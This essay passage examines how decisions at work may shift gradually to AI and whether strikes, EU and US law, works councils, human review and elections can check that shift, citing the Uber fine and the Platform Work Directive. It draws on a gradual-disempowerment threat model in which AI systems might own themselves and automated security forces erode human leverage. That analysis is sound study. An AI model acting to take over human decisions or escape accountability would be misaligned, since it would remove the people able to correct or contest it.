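The moulders at the Watertown foundry went on strike within days of Dwight Merrick arriving with a stopwatch. They knew what had changed and who had changed it. AI may take over decisions without an event that makes this clear to workers. This is an inference from how the software works and from the history of earlier strikes, since no study has directly compared gradual and sudden transfers.

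Suppose a warehouse expects 300 items an hour and raises the figure by half a per cent every week. The first increase is one and a half items an hour, which nobody would strike over. After a year the figure is 389. Decisions can shift to software just as gradually. A manager might at first review every dismissal that the software recommends, then only the disputed ones, then a monthly sample. Nobody announces that the software now dismisses people, so workers have no single event to object to.

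But workers have struck against slow changes before, including the stretch-out in the southern mills, which took most of the 1920s. Employers may also disguise a change, as the Bedaux company did when it renamed its units, but people notice that they are exhausted even if they can't say when the exhaustion began. They may find it much harder to notice a decision that never reaches them, such as software rejecting a job application before any manager sees it.

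Unions can also create an occasion to strike. When a contract expires, members can consider several years of small changes at once and decide whether to strike over them. Hyundai's union could raise the subject of Atlas in its annual wage talks two years before the robots were due in Georgia. Workers without a union have no such date, so gradual change probably protects employers most where workers are already weakest.

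### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička objects that gradual disempowerment scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse, such as companies turning profits into political influence, but leave out feedback that counteracts the harm. People organise when they feel threatened, and Jedlička points to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the screenwriters' strike. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than workers threatened by earlier machines.

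Jedlička also argues that if enough people expect AI to take over, their reaction may redirect its development before it can do so. He calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a predicted point at which AI progress transforms the world. The strike by Hyundai's workers supports the general idea that opposition can come before the technology, since the robots they objected to had yet to arrive.

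One can draw a reply to Jedlička from Kulveit and colleagues, whose paper appeared nineteen months before his. Mobilisation needs leverage, and workers lose leverage when their employer can use AI instead. The textile strikers of 1934 won very little despite their numbers, because the mills could wait. A larger movement of people whom employers don't need might do no better. Jedlička grants that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to halt AI. He adds that a suppressed revolt may strengthen the existing order.

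The reply is a strong argument against the idea that anger alone will stop a near-full transfer, but a much weaker one against acting early, while employers still need people. Dockworkers and actors used that need to win limits on machines that could not yet replace them. Jedlička is therefore right that a scenario without conflict is implausible, but a great deal depends on when the conflict happens and what workers demand. A union that strikes for a bonus in 2026, for example, uses some of its leverage to win something that will not help it keep that leverage.

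### What could replace the lost leverage

AI depends on physical supplies that people can interrupt. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* reports that data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, and that the country's regulator now makes new ones provide matching generation or storage. It also reports that a Chilean court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre in February 2024 because the assessment had not considered how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google withdrew the design and said its next one would use air cooling. In both countries, public bodies changed the projects because of concerns about electricity or water, not jobs, and did not stop data centres altogether.

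Workers who supply data centres with power or equipment might do more. Power-station staff could in principle cut off a data centre, and dockworkers could delay its equipment, though companies can send the most valuable chips by air. AI chips also need advanced memory from three companies, including SK hynix in South Korea. The news site Newsway reported in August 2026 that SK hynix workers had rejected a pay deal by 25 votes, largely because it would have paid 60% of their profit bonus in shares.

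But these workers would have to use their power on other people's behalf. A memory-chip worker whose bonus depends on AI sales has good reason to want more AI. Jedlička expects people like this to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend the technology against those it has harmed. In the United States, the Taft-Hartley Act also limits strikes against other firms. A strike that cut power to hospitals as well as data centres would quickly lose public support.

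Professional licences can give workers leverage even when employers don't need their skill. If only a licensed doctor may sign off a scan, a hospital needs doctors even when its software reads scans better than they do. The doctors could refuse to sign until the hospital met their terms. But the rule guarantees little more than a signature. If a radiologist who used to read 50 scans a day now signs 500 that software has read, the hospital needs one radiologist instead of ten, and that radiologist has little time to question the software's readings. The leverage would also last only as long as legislators kept the rule.

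Consumers can refuse to buy from firms that use AI in ways they dislike. This should work best where they can see the result, as in a film with a synthetic star or a newspaper without reporters. Customers would find it harder to boycott an insurer over claims software they don't know about, especially if every other insurer uses it too. Boycotts also require customers to have money to spend. If AI replaces most paid work and nothing replaces the lost wages, Kulveit and colleagues expect people's spending to count for less and less in the economy.

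## Whether law, works councils and elections survive the transfer of decisions to AI

Boycotts work only when customers have money to spend, and strikes work only when the employer needs the strikers' labor. Legal rights can hold even when people lack this leverage. The stopwatch ban covered army and navy workshops throughout the Depression, when the government could have replaced almost anyone who complained. Laws and works councils might therefore protect people after AI has taken away their leverage.

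The older laws did depend on other conditions. The 1915 riders stopped the pay of a supervisor who ordered a time study, so they worked only if there was a supervisor to punish. Everyone in the foundry could see the stopwatch, which made a breach easy to prove. The arsenal workers also had votes that congressmen wanted. AI could remove the person responsible, make the evidence harder to read, and make officials less dependent on workers.

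### Someone to hold answerable

A court can punish a company without finding out which of its staff made a decision, or whether any of them did. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for letting software suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivate those whose ratings stayed low (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that no human reviewed the deactivations.

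The fine rested mainly on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

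Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls the fine the second-largest ever under European privacy law. Uber has stopped the practice but has appealed. Rijo notes that three earlier Dutch fines on the company are also unresolved.

The weak point of Article 22 is the word "solely", because an employer can try to avoid the article by having somebody click "approve". Courts have not always accepted this. In an earlier case about Uber drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided in 2023 that the human involvement the company described was little more than symbolic. But a regulator has to investigate how much thought went into each approval, and a company can always add slightly more human involvement.

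If a company handed nearly all its decisions to AI, it would still have owners who lose money when a regulator fines it, so fines could survive as a punishment. Kulveit and colleagues mention the possibility that some AI systems will effectively own themselves, in which case a fine might cost no human anything. That prospect is remote, but long before then a company may have nobody on its staff who can explain a dismissal to the person dismissed, or who could have refused to carry it out.

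### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is meant to keep such people in place at companies that organise work through apps. Only a human may restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and name a contact person who can discuss it.

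The worker can then ask for a review, as can a representative acting for them where national law allows it. The platform has two weeks to reply in writing. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Read literally, the directive requires the correction within two weeks of the original decision, which can be before the reply is due. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March, it has until 24 March to answer but must correct a wrongful suspension by 15 March. Courts may have to resolve this conflict.

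The review stays inside the company, although governments must also provide impartial dispute resolution. Under the directive, the staff who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. Amazon's first-line managers have no comparable protection when they excuse a slow worker. But the directive sets no minimum time for reviewing each case, so a platform could employ a few well-trained people and give them far too many cases.

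Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing automated systems or changing them substantially. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay the reasonable cost of an expert to advise the representatives. Platforms must give workers a private way to contact one another, and may not use software to predict whether they will organise. These rules should help couriers who have never met to form a union. But a platform doesn't need the representatives' consent to introduce or change a system, so it can listen to their objections and go ahead anyway.

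The directive also addresses companies that avoid responsibility by denying that they employ anyone. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. Workers hired through subcontractors must get the same protection as those hired directly. Subcontracting is a serious problem in German food delivery, and Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, favour making the platforms employ their couriers directly.

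### Four countries out of 27

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans.

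Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, wrote on the eve of the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that unions fear some governments will use the directive's implementation to weaken existing labour laws. Under its own terms, the directive is not a valid ground for lowering existing protection.

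Until a government writes a directive into national law, a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company. A courier in Berlin can still rely on the GDPR, which applies directly, but not yet on the new deadlines or the protected reviewers. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late governments, though the fines may be too small to deter them. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a €34 million fine on Germany for its delay over a whistle-blower directive, or about 40 cents per resident.

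### Evidence that an inspector can read

Software records far more than a foreman wrote down, but the company keeps the records. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced couriers' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. A courier could notice that she was getting worse shifts, but she had no easy way to see the rule that caused it.

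The Platform Work Directive deals with this by making platforms disclose the main factors in their automated decisions and how much each one counts. Courts can order them to hand over evidence, even if it is confidential. This should work well when software directs people by fixed rules, such as an alert after ten minutes without a scan. It will work less well when an AI system has learned to rank workers from thousands of examples, because a short list of factors may describe the ranking only roughly.

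In a near-full transfer, there would also be too many decisions for people to inspect. Suppose a company's AI makes 50,000 decisions a day and an inspector can read one a minute. In eight hours she gets through 480, or just under 1%. If an abuse affects one decision in 50, a random sample of 480 is almost certain to include a case. If it affects one in 5,000, she has only about a 9% chance of finding one. An inspector with her own AI could read everything, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that humans would then depend on one AI system to tell them what another had done.

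### German works councils and AI

German employers still need the works council's agreement to use technology that can monitor staff. A reform in 2021 added rules on AI. A council that has to assess an AI system doesn't have to prove that it needs an outside expert. The employer must tell the council about plans to use AI in work processes. The council's right to approve guidelines on whom to hire, transfer or dismiss also applies when AI helps to write them.

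The employer must hear the works council before every dismissal, including one that software has recommended, and a dismissal without a hearing is void. The council can object to the dismissal but can't veto it, and the worker can take the case to a labour court.

The council's right over monitoring doesn't cover every use of AI. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The staff used their own accounts through a web browser, so the employer couldn't see what they did there, and the right didn't apply.

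A works council also shrinks with the workforce. A company with 1,000 employees elects a council of 13, three of whom do council work full time on their normal pay. If AI lets the company cut its staff to 150, the council falls to seven members and loses its right to a full-time member. Below five employees, there is no right to a council. The employer would normally have to negotiate with the council over the cuts, and the council could usually force it to accept a plan that compensates those who lose their jobs, but not to keep them. Works councils therefore look strong where software directs people, but as it replaces them, the councils look progressively weaker and their right to limit the monitoring of staff protects fewer people.

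### Rules for ordinary employers

The Platform Work Directive doesn't cover a supermarket that uses software to schedule its cashiers. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October survey of small, medium-sized and mid-sized EU companies in which 42% already used AI or algorithmic management. They argue that existing laws leave gaps. The EU's AI Act treats certain employment systems as high-risk, but it misses tools too simple to count as AI. A system can comply with the GDPR and still set targets that exhaust people.

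The European Commission plans a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management. Aloisi and De Stefano want it to include a right to independent human review, require that harmful systems be suspended, and keep employers responsible for software they buy. They also want unions to bargain over a system's design, because workers who are told about it only shortly before installation have no real influence. In support, they cite an OECD experiment at three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. The firms agreed to take part and may be unusually cooperative, so this is weak evidence about an employer who wants to speed up work.

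Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) gives 15 December as the expected publication date and reports that unions want the European Commission to rework the quality jobs act. Algorithmic management is only one of their concerns. The building workers' federation EFBWW said the 800 workers who rallied in Brussels on 1 December wanted limits on subcontracting, rules for labour intermediaries and stronger inspections.

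American employers face different rules in different states and cities. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, and required a human reviewer to look at other evidence when an employer relied mainly on software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, partly because its notice requirements would have applied to even the most harmless tools. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 requires employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and forbids uses that discriminate, but it doesn't require a human to make the decision.

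Seattle went further for app workers. Since January 2025, it has required platforms to give notice of most deactivations, have a person review them, and let the worker challenge them. As with the warehouse quota laws, whether a worker is protected depends heavily on where they work.

### Whether human review changes decisions

Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or perhaps 15 of every 100 workers surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. Review helped these workers, but they had lost income by then. We can't tell from the survey how many of the others were also innocent, or whether a person reviewing the cases beforehand would have caught the mistakes.

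Experiments give reasons to doubt that people can oversee AI decisions well. In a 2019 study, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend or miss a court date, with help from a computer's risk estimate. The participants did worse than the computer alone, and couldn't judge their own accuracy or the computer's. In a 2025 study at the University of Washington, 528 people chose among job applicants with recommendations from a simulated AI. When the AI was severely biased by race, they followed it about 90% of the time. Green also examined 41 policies that required humans to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what these policies expect.

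These were artificial tasks, and the participants could not speak to the people they were judging. A human reviewer is most useful when she can find out something that isn't in the software's data. Deliveroo's system recorded that a courier had missed a shift, but a person who telephoned him could have learned that he was in hospital. Reviewers who see only the software's score and the data behind it have much less to add.

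Decisions can also get worse when people overrule software. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that used a computerised test to rank applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who overruled the ranking more often ended up with workers who quit or were fired sooner. If this becomes common, a law that requires human decisions will make employers' decisions less accurate as well as adding to their wage bill. Its supporters would have to argue that a person should decide whether someone keeps their job even when software would decide better. That position is reasonable, but a legislature under pressure from employers may find it hard to defend.

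### What parliaments talk about

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 to find out what politicians want to do about AI and work. They searched by keyword for speeches that might be relevant, had an AI model classify them, and compared a sample of its classifications with those of human coders. On whether a speech was about AI and work, the model's classification matched the lead coder's in 97.8% of cases.

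The subject is growing from a very low base. On their figures, about one speech in 520 dealt with AI and work in 2023, and about one in 175 in early 2026. The responses that speakers proposed break down as follows:

| Response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Encouraging and investing in AI | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensating people who lose out | 2.3% |

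When speakers described AI as a threat to work, just over half of what they said was about lost jobs and income, and about a fifth was about control in the workplace. But they seldom proposed rules on that control. Algorithmic management, platform work and human oversight together made up 13% of mentions of regulation, or roughly 3% of all responses. Politicians who wanted to regulate AI talked more about copyright and the creative industries.

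Chueri and Törnberg found that only the radical left mainly wanted to regulate AI, while greens were evenly split. Conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats overwhelmingly presented AI as an opportunity. So did the radical right, even though workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for it. Social democrats, the unions' traditional allies, saw threat and opportunity about equally but leaned towards encouraging AI. Parties in government were somewhat keener on AI than parties in opposition.

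Politicians' speeches don't always predict the laws they pass, and Chueri and Törnberg warn that visible job losses could quickly change the debate. Frank Murphy and the New Deal would have been hard to predict from what American politicians were saying in 1928. For now, though, few large parties are competing on this issue for the votes of workers who want limits on automated management.

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry tended to be more pessimistic about politics and more likely to think the system was "rigged", especially if they valued their work for more than the money. The survey can't show which belief came first. But such voters may turn against the existing parties without demanding any particular rule about who decides what at work.

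### Whether states serve people because they need them

Workers' votes may also have less influence if governments no longer need workers for anything else. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers became more responsive because they needed their subjects' taxes and military service. Rulers who wanted a productive workforce and a willing army had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue are often under less of this pressure, because they can fund themselves and buy the loyalty of a small elite.

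The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave a related explanation for the spread of the vote in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their model, the poor can threaten revolution only now and then. The rich could respond by promising to share their wealth, but the poor know that the rich may break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable. The threat depends on people's ability to revolt, so it could survive the loss of their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken it too, through surveillance and automated security forces.

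Both accounts leave out a good deal. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, though there was no danger that they would overthrow the government. Norway has been rich in oil since the 1970s and has remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong by then. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet rich countries spend heavily on them, largely because they vote.

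Rights can also outlast the reasons for granting them. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after campaigners argued that a man old enough for the draft was old enough to vote. The draft ended two years later, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. Taking it away would have required a constitutional amendment.

Black voters in the American South had a constitutional right too. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of race, but from 1890 southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and similar devices to get around it. In Louisiana, the number of registered black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The amendment remained law throughout, but it stopped protecting black voters once the federal government no longer enforced it. Southern landowners still badly needed black workers, but this dependence didn't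 protect the workers' rights either.

The two cases suggest that a right can outlast the need that produced it, as long as somebody with power is willing to enforce it. When software only directs people or takes over part of their work, states still depend on them. Personal income tax and social security contributions bring in roughly half of tax revenue in rich countries, and people still staff the courts, the police and the army.

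If nearly all decisions were transferred to AI, the state might get most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies and use AI for much of its own work. Elections could continue, but Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI for advice on what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Officials could no longer block an order by refusing to carry it out. At Flint, Governor Murphy chose not to use the National Guard against the strikers, and he also had to consider how the guardsmen would behave if he did. A governor with an automated guard would have to consider only his own conscience and the next election.

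Existing labour laws may speed up the transfer of decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that employers of people must pay minimum wages, meet safety standards and contribute to social security, while AI has few equivalent costs. Each new protection for human workers can therefore make AI slightly more attractive to employers. Governments could offset this by taxing AI or by requiring every firm to have people make decisions, but governments compete with one another. In the speeches that Chueri and Törnberg classed as describing a threat, about 15% of the content concerned falling behind in the AI economy.

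### How long the law takes

Checks on the stopwatch and the assembly line often took decades:

| Start | Response | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Watertown strike, 1911 | Stopwatch rider, 1915 | under 4 |
| Watertown strike, 1911 | Wagner Act, 1935 | 24 |
| Ford's first moving line, 1913 | Ford's first union contract, 1941 | 28 |
| Commission's proposal on platform work, 2021 | Deadline for national laws, 2026 | 5 |
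| Uber's automated deactivations, from 2018 | Dutch fine, 2026 | 8 |

The measured delay depends heavily on which dates are chosen. The Wagner Act came when it did because of the Depression and the Democrats' victories. It wasn't a delayed answer to the moulders at Watertown, who had their ban within four years, and it put no limit on time study. Ford's workers got a shorter day and a large pay rise within months of the first moving line, but no say over its speed. Most of the countries that signed up to the Platform Work Directive still had no national law when its deadline passed, so five years is the minimum delay.

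Still, the long delays did less damage than they might have, because Ford needed people on its line in 1941 as much as it had in 1913, and its workers could still stop production 28 years later. If AI made most of a company's workers unnecessary within ten years, a union that took 28 years to organise them would be far too late. A law might still help after 28 years, but only if voters could get it passed without the threat of a strike.

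How fast companies will hand over work and decisions to AI is disputed. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on what AI can do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But a hospital or an insurer has to reorganise its work, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes before it can rely on a new system. On this view, handing over nearly all work and decisions may take long enough for laws to catch up, and the three researchers want institutions reformed in the meantime.

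Their argument is more reassuring about whole companies than about single decisions. Replacing an insurer's claims department is a large reorganisation, but letting software suspend workers whose ratings fall too low can be a small change to an existing app. Uber was doing this by 2018. Legislatures and regulators are also slow, and so far they have been slower than the companies they regulate.
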